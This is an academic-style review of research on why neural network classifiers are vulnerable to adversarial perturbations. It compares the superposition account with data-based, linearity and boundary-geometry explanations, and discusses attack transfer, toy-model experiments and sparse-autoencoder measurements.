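The new attacks fooled the original network almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, even those outside the group of ten. A network trained on the relabelled images learned their visible content rather than the perturbations, so it classified clean images of cats as deer. The second term may have made this easier by adding faint evidence for the true class. If so, the perturbations do contain useful patterns, but these point to the true class rather than the new label.

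Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The cause here is overfitting, because fitting wrong labels bends the decision boundary towards the data. This explanation doesn't require superposition, although a defender of superposition could answer that a network which memorises about 1,000 exceptions has many extra features to represent.

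There is more than one kind of adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their response and said they had never claimed that useful features cause all of them. They also pointed out that a new network learned nothing from the attacks that didn't transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful patterns. Nakkiran had to add a term to the search to find attacks that exploit one network's peculiarities, so ordinary attacks probably rely mostly on something that networks have in common. That could be useful patterns in the data, shared interference or both.

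### Linearity, dimension, boundaries and rank

Several older accounts do not depend on what the features mean. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) blamed the fact that networks behave almost linearly over small distances. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, an attacker who changes each value by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

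A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing each by 0.01 can shift the score by about 31 times the average size of a weight. The superposition argument uses the same kind of sum, with overlaps in place of weights. Stevinson and colleagues therefore treat their account as a refinement of the linearity account. In their version, linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the feature geometry determines the sensitive directions. But linearity alone isn't enough to explain the attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite attacks that work outside the region where the network is nearly linear, and evidence that classifiers that are less linear are no more robust.

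Another argument, from high-dimensional geometry, is that for some distributions of data any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can resist small changes. This could limit robustness, but it can't explain why ordinary networks do so badly, because adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 70.9% with the same images in the same number of dimensions.

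Tanay and Griffin (2016) looked at the shape of the decision boundary instead. Natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and training constrains the boundary only where there are data. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies almost along that surface, so that a small step off the surface crosses the boundary. They saw this as a form of overfitting that regularisation, which penalises overly complex solutions, might fix. The mislabelled-image experiment counts against this as a general explanation, because a new network trained on the mislabelled images should not learn to recognise clean ones if the attacks only exploited an accident of the boundary. But the explanation fits the black and white squares quite well. It is also compatible with superposition, since Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on overlapping features to leave the surface of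 natural data by activating features in unnatural combinations.

Too little data may also contribute. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) described a task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their view, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each example.

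The most recent of these accounts concerns low-rank weights. The rank of a layer's weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. Stevinson and colleagues cite work by Savostianova and colleagues (2023) and Barsbey and colleagues (2026) that links low rank to vulnerability, because such layers can stretch some directions far more than others. A small change along a heavily stretched direction has a large effect. Low rank also forces features to overlap when there are more features than independent directions. But two layers of the same rank can have different overlaps, so rank alone is not enough to predict which attack will work.

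A low-rank network isn't always easier to fool. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method that removes most of a network's parameters while controlling how unevenly its layers stretch their inputs. In one test, an image classifier that had lost 95% of its parameters got 84.8% right under the strongest attack, compared with 33.2% for the full network. However, the test used attacks made for the full network, so the compressed one faced only transferred attacks. A network compressed without that control still got 76.0% right, so much of the apparent gain could come from attacks that failed to transfer.

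### Is superposition only a by-product?

Someone who favours the data account can accept the toy-model results and still doubt that superposition causes vulnerability. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to exploit, and some of these will be fragile. Vulnerability and superposition would then rise together even if overlap between features did nothing to make the network vulnerable.

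Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gives this objection some support. He repeated Gorton and Lewis's adversarial training on toy networks of the same size, but made 30 of the 100 features large and 70 small. The small ones stood for non-robust features, since an attack could easily overwrite them. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features. At two of the levels, ordinary training dropped none. So the adversarially trained networks had less superposition because they had fewer features left to represent.

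The feature sizes make this result less surprising. The large features were 30 times the size of the small ones, so dropping a small feature added only 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a large one. When features were absent 90% of the time, the attacker could change the input by about 0.9 in total, more than four times the largest value a small feature could take. Keeping the small features would therefore have reduced the network's ordinary error only slightly, while exposing it to much larger errors under attack. In another experiment, Elimadi gave all 100 features the same distribution, so the data gave no reason to call any of them non-robust. Adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training did. The harm from sharing dimensions explains that result better, so the two accounts may each describe part of what adversarial training does.

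The shape of a network provides another argument against superposition as the cause of vulnerability. A narrow layer has to carry more information per neuron than a wide one, so if dense packing caused vulnerability, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. This is weak evidence without a measurement of superposition in those networks, because the narrow ones may not have more of it. If two networks learn the same features with the same total number of neurons, the features in each might share directions to a similar extent, and depth could improve robustness for some other reason.

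Superposition would not be easy to measure in ordinary classifiers. Features per dimension depends on the size of the weights, which is a bigger problem in these classifiers than in the toy models. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but leaves every classification unchanged. In a toy model, doubling the weights would also change the error, because the model uses the same weights to store the features and read them back.

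Researchers can find some evidence for the data account without training a network. Very wide networks behave approximately like kernel machines, which classify each new input by comparing it with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used this approximation to extract patterns that were useful for classification but meaningless to people. This suggests that the patterns come from the data and the general design of the network, but it doesn't show that a real network uses them.

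### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, which puts them between the two camps. In their view, an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. They expect superposition to matter most in networks with little capacity for their task, and think it may be secondary elsewhere.

Their experiments show only that superposition can cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability can occur without it. The example with two measurements does show that it can, and the black and white squares make this plausible for a trained network. So the mixed view is right that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability, but the reasons come mostly from the rival accounts.

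Superposition is a less convincing explanation for non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network represents it, so the same feature could be robust when it has its own direction and fragile when it interferes with others. This must be true of some features, but the second measurement in the example has a dimension to itself and is still fragile, because the two classes differ so little on it. Rearranging the directions would not help. To be more robust, the classifier would have to rely less on that measurement, which would lower its accuracy on clean inputs.

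## Do overlapping features determine which attacks succeed?

The number of features per dimension can indicate how vulnerable a toy network is overall, but not which inputs an attacker should change. That depends on the feature geometry. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked out the best attack on a simple classifier from its feature geometry, then checked whether an ordinary search finds the same attack. They revised the paper for ICML 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, with larger experiments on image classifiers.

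### A classifier with known feature directions

In the toy task, the input is a list of numbers divided into groups of equal size, one for each class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. For example, with three classes and two numbers per class, the input (0.9, 0), (0.4, 0.3), (0, 0) belongs to the first class because the groups sum to 0.9, 0.7 and 0. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1.

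The network's encoder matrix $W_e$ turns the input into *m* activations, and its decoder matrix $W_d$ turns these into one score for each of the *k* classes. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the classes must share dimensions. The main version has no biases or ReLUs, so the scores are a linear function of the input.

After training, the inputs in each group had nearly the same direction in the bottleneck, and the decoder read the class's score along that direction. Each class therefore behaves like a single feature with a known direction.

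### The best attack on a linear classifier

Suppose the correct class is *s* and the attacker wants the network to choose *t*. Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the decoder's directions for these classes. A change δ to the input changes the activations by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the lead of *t* over *s* by

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot W_e\,\delta \;=\; \delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

For a change of fixed length, an inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

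$$\delta^{*} \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

This is Proposition 1 of Stevinson and colleagues. It means that the attacker should change input *i*, whose encoder direction is $v_i$, in proportion to $v_i\cdot w_t - v_i\cdot w_s$, its overlap with the target class minus its overlap with the correct class. If classes do not overlap, this difference is zero for every input that belongs to neither class, so the attacker can only add evidence for the target class and remove evidence for the correct one. If classes do overlap, the attacker can also use inputs that belong to unrelated classes.

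The example below is a calculation, not a measurement. Six classes with one input each share two dimensions, and neighbouring directions are 60° apart. The input is 1 for the class at 0° and 0 for the rest. The attacker wants the network to choose the class at 60° and makes the most effective change of length 0.3.

| Class at | Change to the input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (correct) | −0.087 | 1.000 | 0.740 |
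| 60° (target) | +0.087 | 0.500 | 0.760 |
| 120° | +0.173 | −0.500 | 0.020 |
| 180° | +0.087 | −1.000 | −0.740 |
| 240° | −0.087 | −0.500 | −0.760 |
| 300° | −0.173 | 0.500 | −0.020 |

The two largest changes are to the classes at 120° and 300°, neither of which the attacker cares about. The correct answer is still obvious from the input, where the class at 0° has 0.913 and no other class has more than 0.173. But the network now chooses the class at 60°.

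The attack narrowed the real gap between the correct class and the target by 0.173, while the gap between their scores changed by 0.520, three times as much. When the directions are evenly spread, this ratio equals the number of classes per dimension. It falls to 1 when each class has its own dimension, and then no attack can change the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

### Attacks that a search finds

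Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size and ran 1,000 PGD attacks on each. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the successful attacks matched the formula, with 1 meaning that two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular. In 2026, other researchers independently replicated the comparison and added a stricter baseline.

| Classes | Width | Original attacks | Replicated attacks | Random changes that succeeded |
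|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators think their match is closer because they kept searching for the best perturbation they could find, whereas the original search stopped as soon as the network's answer changed.

The original baseline was random perturbations, which scored about zero. This comparison is too easy because most random perturbations do not fool the network. The replicators therefore added a second baseline, using only random perturbations that did fool it. In the smallest network, these had a similarity of 0.64 to the best attack, because a perturbation has to point partly in the right direction to push the activations over a decision boundary. The attacks still match the formula much better than this second baseline does, especially in the larger networks.

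But even a perfect match would be poor evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the perturbation in the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. PGD follows the gradient, so it should find this perturbation whether or not the features overlap. The replication confirmed this, since the attacks matched the formula just as well in networks without compression, where they failed to cross the boundary. The match therefore mostly shows that PGD works. Superposition does change the best perturbation, which then includes inputs from unrelated classes.

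Attacks that don't have access to the gradient are a better test. Stevinson and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small trial changes to the input, and got similarities of 0.86 with 30 classes and 0.79 with 90. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, reached 0.55 with 90 classes. The researchers call these results preliminary.

The replicators also attacked every ordered pair of classes and found that the success rate rose with the interference between the two classes. This result comes closest to answering the question directly because it compares different attacks on the same kind of network. In the toy model, the overlaps help predict both which attacks will succeed and what those attacks look like.

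### Removing the overlap

If overlap causes the vulnerability, attacks should fail when features don't overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues made the bottleneck as wide as the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation budget they tried. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs, which is consistent with the formula.

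They also kept the width fixed and increased the number of classes. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy, alongside the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Width 2, original | Width 2, replication | Width 5, original | Width 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

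At width 5 without compression, no attack succeeded, but the original robust accuracy is 92.0%. These results seem contradictory but use different definitions, and the paper does not reconcile them. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer. Robust accuracy falls whenever the network no longer assigns an input to its original class, even if that class is no longer correct.

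Suppose two groups have sums of 1.00 and 0.95. An attacker can easily make the second sum larger, and a perfect network should then change its answer. The changed answer lowers robust accuracy, but it is not a successful adversarial example. With *p* inputs per class, an attack of length ε can reverse the true order of two groups whenever their sums differ by less than $\varepsilon\sqrt{2p}$. These near ties, and any inputs the network got wrong before the attack, can account for the missing 8%.

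Near ties also become more common as the number of classes grows, so they could explain some of the fall in robust accuracy that seems in the table to come from compression. They probably don't explain most of it, because robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions but only 75.8% with four classes in two dimensions, even though there were fewer classes to tie.

The replicators found the same steady decline, but some of their figures are quite different. At width 2, they trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made their networks more robust. At width 5, most of their figures are lower, which they attribute to a stronger attack with larger steps and five random starting points. Stevinson and colleagues describe using five starting points, but their released code does not use them. When the replicators ran that code unchanged, robust accuracy at width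 5 was 95.0% without compression and 97.0% with two classes per dimension, so slight compression did not visibly reduce robustness to the weaker attack.

These differences complicate the claim that the amount of compression determines vulnerability, because three classes per dimension at width 2 gave 31% in one set of networks and 50% in the other. Vulnerability also depended on the data. In a test with eight classes in two dimensions, included in the first version of the paper, robust accuracy was 56.3% when the features occurred independently and 34.8% when they were strongly correlated. Clean accuracy was also lower with correlated features (94.2%, compared with 99.6%), but that explains only a small part of the gap. The arrangement of the features probably explains some of the rest.

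### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Because nobody can list all the features of a trained image classifier, Stevinson and colleagues worked with its classes, which are known. They put a bottleneck just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. A linear encoder reduced the network's final activations to between 2 and 10 numbers, and a linear decoder turned these into scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the revised paper, they trained the whole network together with the bottleneck.

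For each attack, they compared two profiles over the eight classes other than the original and the target. One profile came from the bottleneck's geometry and the other from the image's perturbation. If attacks exploit the overlaps between classes, the two profiles should agree. The table gives the mean correlation between them for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, along with the networks' accuracy.

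| Width | Profile correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The geometry predicts the attack profile very well when the bottleneck is tight, but hardly at all when it has ten dimensions. The trend is weaker for stronger attacks but still present. At four times the budget, the correlation falls from 0.78 with two dimensions to 0.30 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation at the smaller budget is 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

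The fall in correlation doesn't depend on a particular architecture or on the bottleneck badly damaging the network. The width-2 transformer is a poor classifier, but a ResNet-50 had 94.5% clean accuracy at width 2 and 97.2% at width 10, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. In an MLP-Mixer, which has a different design from both, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

Some of the high correlation could be a consequence of how the experimenters built the network. At width 2, all ten scores depend on only two numbers, so pushing an image towards one class has to change the other scores in a fairly fixed pattern, which is what interference means.

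Varying weight decay, a common training penalty that discourages large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without an imposed bottleneck, which makes the result less artificial. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that superposition can emerge under ordinary training. Superposition strictly requires more features than dimensions, so classes that overlap when each could have its own dimension do not meet the definition. But an attacker can exploit the overlap either way, so overlap may matter in more networks than a count of features and dimensions would suggest.

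### The shape of an attack and its success

The last column of the transformer table is much harder to reconcile with the idea that overlap determines whether attacks succeed. Accuracy under attack was between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width, including width 10, where the ten classes had enough dimensions to avoid overlapping. The width-2 network kept 20% of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 15% kept at width 10.

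Compression reduces a network's capacity, which might make it more fragile in every way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this possibility with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, roughly in line with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack barely changed. They conclude that the vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity and that the pattern fits a specific geometric mechanism.

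The first conclusion is reasonable. But the same comparison is evidence against overlap in the bottleneck being the main cause, because removing most of that overlap did not make the network more robust. Weaker attacks might still reveal a difference, since one is hard to detect when an attack lowers accuracy to 12%.

The first version of the paper did report such a difference. The researchers trained a smaller transformer without a bottleneck, froze it and then trained a bottleneck on top. As the bottleneck narrowed, robust accuracy fell even relative to clean accuracy. Attacks made for the bottlenecked network shifted the original transformer's scores in a similar way but did not change its answers, which fits the researchers' account. However, the search stopped as soon as an attack succeeded on the bottlenecked network, and that network was less accurate, so many images may already have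 been close to its decision boundaries. An attack just large enough for such an image could easily fail on a network whose boundaries were further from it.

A small extension of Proposition 1 shows why the shape of an attack and its success can come apart. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the bottleneck's activations respond to small changes in a given image. For a small perturbation, the best attack is approximately

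$$\delta^{*} \;\propto\; J^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

and the most it can shift the score difference is

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert J^{\top}(w_t - w_s)\rVert$$

The attack succeeds if this shift exceeds the correct class's lead. The overlaps between classes affect $w_t - w_s$ and how the other scores move, which explains why they help to predict the profile. But *J* depends on every layer before the decoder. If those layers turn a tiny change to the pixels into a large change in the bottleneck, the attack succeeds even if all the class directions are perpendicular.

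The toy model had only one layer before the decoder, so removing the overlap there removed the problem. A transformer has many layers that could amplify the perturbation. They may do so because their own features overlap, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, or for some other reason. The bottleneck experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, because they measure overlap only at the end of the network.

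### Attacks on ResNet18 seen through sparse autoencoders

Gorton and Lewis looked inside classifiers without inserting a bottleneck, using ResNet18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet in 2020. One network had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against attacks of length 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages in these networks and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition.

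They reasoned that a layer with more superposition is harder to reconstruct because it has more features in total, more active features per image, and close overlaps that make the features harder to tell apart. They allowed each autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active latents per input. At each setting, the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, as predicted.

Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change that would reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error without reducing superposition. But a robust network's activations may contain less information. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile patterns in the images, as the data account holds, the autoencoder has less to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which rules out an effect of overall scale but not the possibility that the activations vary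 in fewer directions. The result therefore doesn't distinguish well between fewer features and less overlap.

In a second test, they counted how many latents were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition. If attacks work by activating many interfering features, attacked images should have more active latents than clean ones. The table shows the mean counts at each of the four stages and at the first convolution, the layer that receives the image.

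| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Attacked images had more active latents in every stage, but the count rose 2.8-fold only under PGD, an iterative attack, in the last stage. The one-step attack, which follows the gradient once, raised the count there by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that has built up through the layers.

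That interpretation fits the steady growth of the PGD effect after the second stage. Another explanation is that PGD produces activations unlike any in the autoencoder's training data, and the autoencoder needs many latents to approximate them. The one-step attack shows that altering an image is not enough to cause a large rise in the last stage, but it is also a weaker attack. A comparison with equally unusual activations that did not result from an attack would help. The count also doesn't establish that the additional latents caused the wrong answer. Testing that would require suppressing them and checking whether the network recovered.

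### When adversarial training adds features

Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition by the measure that Bereska and colleagues developed in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. Their measure also starts with a sparse autoencoder, but uses the activity of its latents instead of its reconstruction error. For each latent *i*, they add up its activation over all the samples and divide by the total activation of all latents. This gives the latent's share $p_i$. They then calculate the entropy of the shares and the effective number of features, *F*:

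$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}$$

Their measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons in the layer. If ten latents each account for a tenth of the activity, *F* is 10. If one accounts for 55% and the other nine for 5% each, *F* is 5.3, because latents that contribute little to the activity add less to the entropy.

In toy models that represented 20 features with five neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' weights, which the autoencoder never saw. But the measure also depends on the autoencoder's training settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same settings.

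They then trained networks of several types and sizes against attacks of increasing strength. With two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. With three, it tended to rise under weak attacks and fall under stronger ones. Networks with more capacity were more likely to gain features. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose considerably in the later ones.

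This seems to contradict the finding that robust ResNet18 networks were easier to reconstruct, but both results could be right for several reasons. One is that Gorton and Lewis used networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, which is much harder than sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten. Bereska and colleagues also found fewer features after adversarial training on harder tasks.

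The two measures also capture different properties. Reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents depends mainly on how many features each image activates, while the entropy depends on how evenly activity is spread over features across the whole dataset. For example, one layer might have 1,000 equally common features, with eight active on each image. An autoencoder with eight active latents could reconstruct it well, while *F* would be about 1,000. Another layer might have 100 features, with 50 active at a time. The same autoencoder would reconstruct it badly, while *F* would be only about 100. A network that changed from the second arrangement to the first would have less superposition as measured by reconstruction error but more as measured by *F*.

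*F* can rise without any new features. In the example with ten latents, adversarial training could raise *F* from 5.3 to 10 by making the network use the latents more equally. The fitted trends also combine clean and attacked inputs, and the attacks were stronger for networks trained on stronger attacks. If attacks activate additional latents, as they did in ResNet18, this could explain part of the increase in *F* on easy tasks, but not the decreases on hard ones.

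Neither measure includes the overlaps between features, which an attack would exploit. Entropy is especially insensitive to rare features, since they contribute little to the total activity. Networks can store these features on overlapping directions with the least harm to performance, but an attacker can activate them no matter how rare they are. A robust network might therefore use more features while arranging them so that the ones an attacker can easily combine interfere less. So the results of Bereska and colleagues are good evidence that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, but much weaker evidence against the claim that interference makes networks vulnerable.

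### Vulnerability without overlap

In the first version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network was easy to fool even though its features did not overlap. They left the experiment out of the revision, but it supports their claim that superposition is not necessary for vulnerability.

The network's task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Each of the two numbers *a* and *b* enters as a list with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros everywhere else. The network learned to convert the numbers into waves. For a few frequencies ω, it represented $\sin(\omega a)$, $\cos(\omega a)$ and the same functions of *b*, then combined them with the identity

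$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

It classified every clean input correctly, and the directions for the sines and cosines were perpendicular.

The researchers then let an attacker make small changes to every entry in the list for *a*. The changes that succeeded were waves with the same frequencies that the network had learned. Small waves at these frequencies add up over all the entries and distort the sines and cosines that the network calculates, so the network combines the wrong values and gives the wrong sum. Changing only one frequency was not enough, because the others still favoured the right answer.

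Knowing this, the researchers constructed an attack without searching for one. For the sum 0 + 0, their attack needed a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry. Building a working attack from their explanation is stronger evidence that they understood the mechanism than a similarity score would be.

They also trained the network with a method that guarantees robustness up to a given perturbation size. This raised accuracy under changes of up to 0.002 per entry from 0% to 96%. Larger attacks still succeeded and still used the network's frequencies, so the training had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not removed it.

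When small waves are added to a list, the original number still has by far the largest entry, so a network that simply looked for the largest entry would get the sum right. It is reasonable to call that sum correct, even though the altered lists do not correspond exactly to any number. The experiment therefore shows that a network can be fragile because of how it calculates its answer, even if every feature has its own direction.

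Superposition could still play an indirect part in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that interference in an early layer could disturb the input to a fragile calculation like this one in a later layer. The interference and the fragile calculation would then both contribute to the error, and it would be hard to say which one caused it.

### Intermediate layers and large models

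The direct tests of feature geometry all use features that the experimenters know in advance, either the groups of inputs in the toy task or an image classifier's output classes. In an ordinary network, most of the interference would be between unlabelled features in the intermediate layers. Nobody has used the overlaps in those layers to predict which attacks will succeed. In the toy experiments, researchers could remove the overlap to see whether the attacks stopped working, but they cannot do this in the intermediate layers of an ordinary network.

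Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to study such layers in the image encoder of a CLIP model, which learned to match pictures with captions. They used existing sparse autoencoders, which represent the encoder's 768-dimensional activations with 49,152 latents, to compare 10,000 images before and after successful attacks. They call this a feasibility study and do not claim that it confirms their mechanism. A firm conclusion would be difficult in any case, because if the autoencoder's overlaps failed to predict an attack, either the theory or the autoencoder's features might be wrong.

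For larger models, the argument depends on superposition persisting with scale. A larger model has more dimensions, but it also seems to represent more features, and researchers need larger dictionaries to reconstruct its activations. Stevinson and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025), who found that larger language models are only slightly more robust. This finding is compatible with their account, but large models would also remain vulnerable under many other explanations.

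The type of attack also matters. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly has more freedom to combine interfering features than one who can change only a small patch, or who needs one perturbation that works on every image. Stevinson and colleagues say that patch attacks, universal perturbations and jailbreaks of language models may be unable to activate the right combinations. An attacker usually has to give a language model whole tokens, so the perturbation that would best exploit the feature geometry may not correspond to any text.

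## Does shared geometry explain why an attack transfers?

If the overlaps between feature directions determine the best attack on a network, two networks with the same overlaps should be vulnerable to the same attack. Stevinson and colleagues use this idea to explain why attacks transfer. Their explanation requires matching overlaps to be enough for an attack to transfer, which is easy to prove for a linear network. It also requires separately trained networks to end up with matching overlaps, and whether they do depends on the training data.

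### Rotated copies of a network

The best attack on the linear classifier in the toy task is proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. Now suppose a second network has the same directions, all rotated together in the bottleneck. If *Q* is the matrix of the rotation, so that $Q^{\top}Q = I$, the second network has the encoder $QW_e$ and the class directions $Qw_c$. Its best attack is

$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

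The rotation cancels, so the same change to the input is the most effective attack on both networks (Proposition 2 of Stevinson and colleagues). For example, rotating the six-class network by 90° moves the activation vector of the first class from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The two networks give the same scores to every input, although someone comparing them neuron by neuron would find little in common.

That makes the proposition less surprising, because networks that compute the same function have the same weaknesses. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for any invertible linear map between two networks' activations, as long as the readout compensates for it. For example, one network could double the first coordinate of its activations and halve the weight its readout gives that coordinate. Its feature directions would then overlap differently,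 yet every attack on the input would still transfer. Matching geometry is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The difference hardly matters in the toy task, because the network writes and reads each class along nearly the same direction, which rules out this kind of stretching.

Attacks that change the activations directly transfer much less well than attacks on the input. If a random rotation relates two networks with *H* activations, the average size of the best such attack's effect on the other network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 activations, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the images worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Attacks on the activations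 mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. The perturbations were large, at least 0.25 per value, so the experiment is weaker evidence about barely visible changes. We would also expect the activation attacks to fail to transfer if the networks' internal codes had nothing in common.

### Same plane, different arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues use two small networks to show that the arrangement of the directions matters, not just the number of dimensions. Each network represents three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both networks, but class 3 lies at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in network A and at $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ in network B.

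Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify an input from class 1 as class 2. Under the formula, the attacker changes the input for class 3 in proportion to $v_3 \cdot (v_2 - v_1)$. This product is zero in network A, because the input for class 3 adds equally to the scores of classes 1 and 2 and so cannot affect which is higher. In network B it is −1.41, so the attacker changes the input for class 3 more than the input for class 1 or class 2.

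The table goes beyond the paper by calculating how the attack on B affects A. The clean input is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the others, and the attack has a length of 0.6.

| Class | Change to the input | Input after | Score in network A | Score in network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 (target) | +0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| 3 | −0.424 | −0.424 | 0.283 | −0.141 |

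Network B now chooses class 2, while network A still gives the right answer, even though the attack on B has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the best attack on A. Both attacks weaken class 1 and strengthen class 2. In network A, this narrows the gap between the two classes' scores exactly as fast as it narrows the real gap, so it can't fool A about these two classes. The attack fools B through the part that depends on class 3, and that part doesn't carry over to A. Two networks can therefore have fairly similar best attacks and still share few adversarial examples.

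Both networks have rank 2, so rank alone can't determine the attack. Stevinson and colleagues add that the two share a principal subspace, but this is true only in the bottleneck, where any two networks that fill the plane would share one. They differ on the input side, where network A does not respond to a change of (1, 1, −1.41) and network B does not respond to a change of (1, −1, −1.41). An account of vulnerability based on which input changes have no effect on a network could therefore also distinguish them.

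### How data could fix the arrangement

Networks that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to arrange their features in the same way. The best argument that they might comes from linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it using the same weights *W*. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, build on a classical result about the best such network with *m* dimensions:

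$$W^{\top}W = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i u_i^{\top}$$

Here $u_1$ is the data's first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, $u_2$ is the second, and so on. The left side is the table of overlaps between the features, and the right side depends only on the data. Every training run that reaches the optimum therefore produces the same overlaps, so the networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is the condition in Proposition 2.

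The rule has an exception when the features are independent and vary equally. No direction in the data then varies more than any other, so every choice of *m* dimensions is equally good, and different networks can learn different arrangements.

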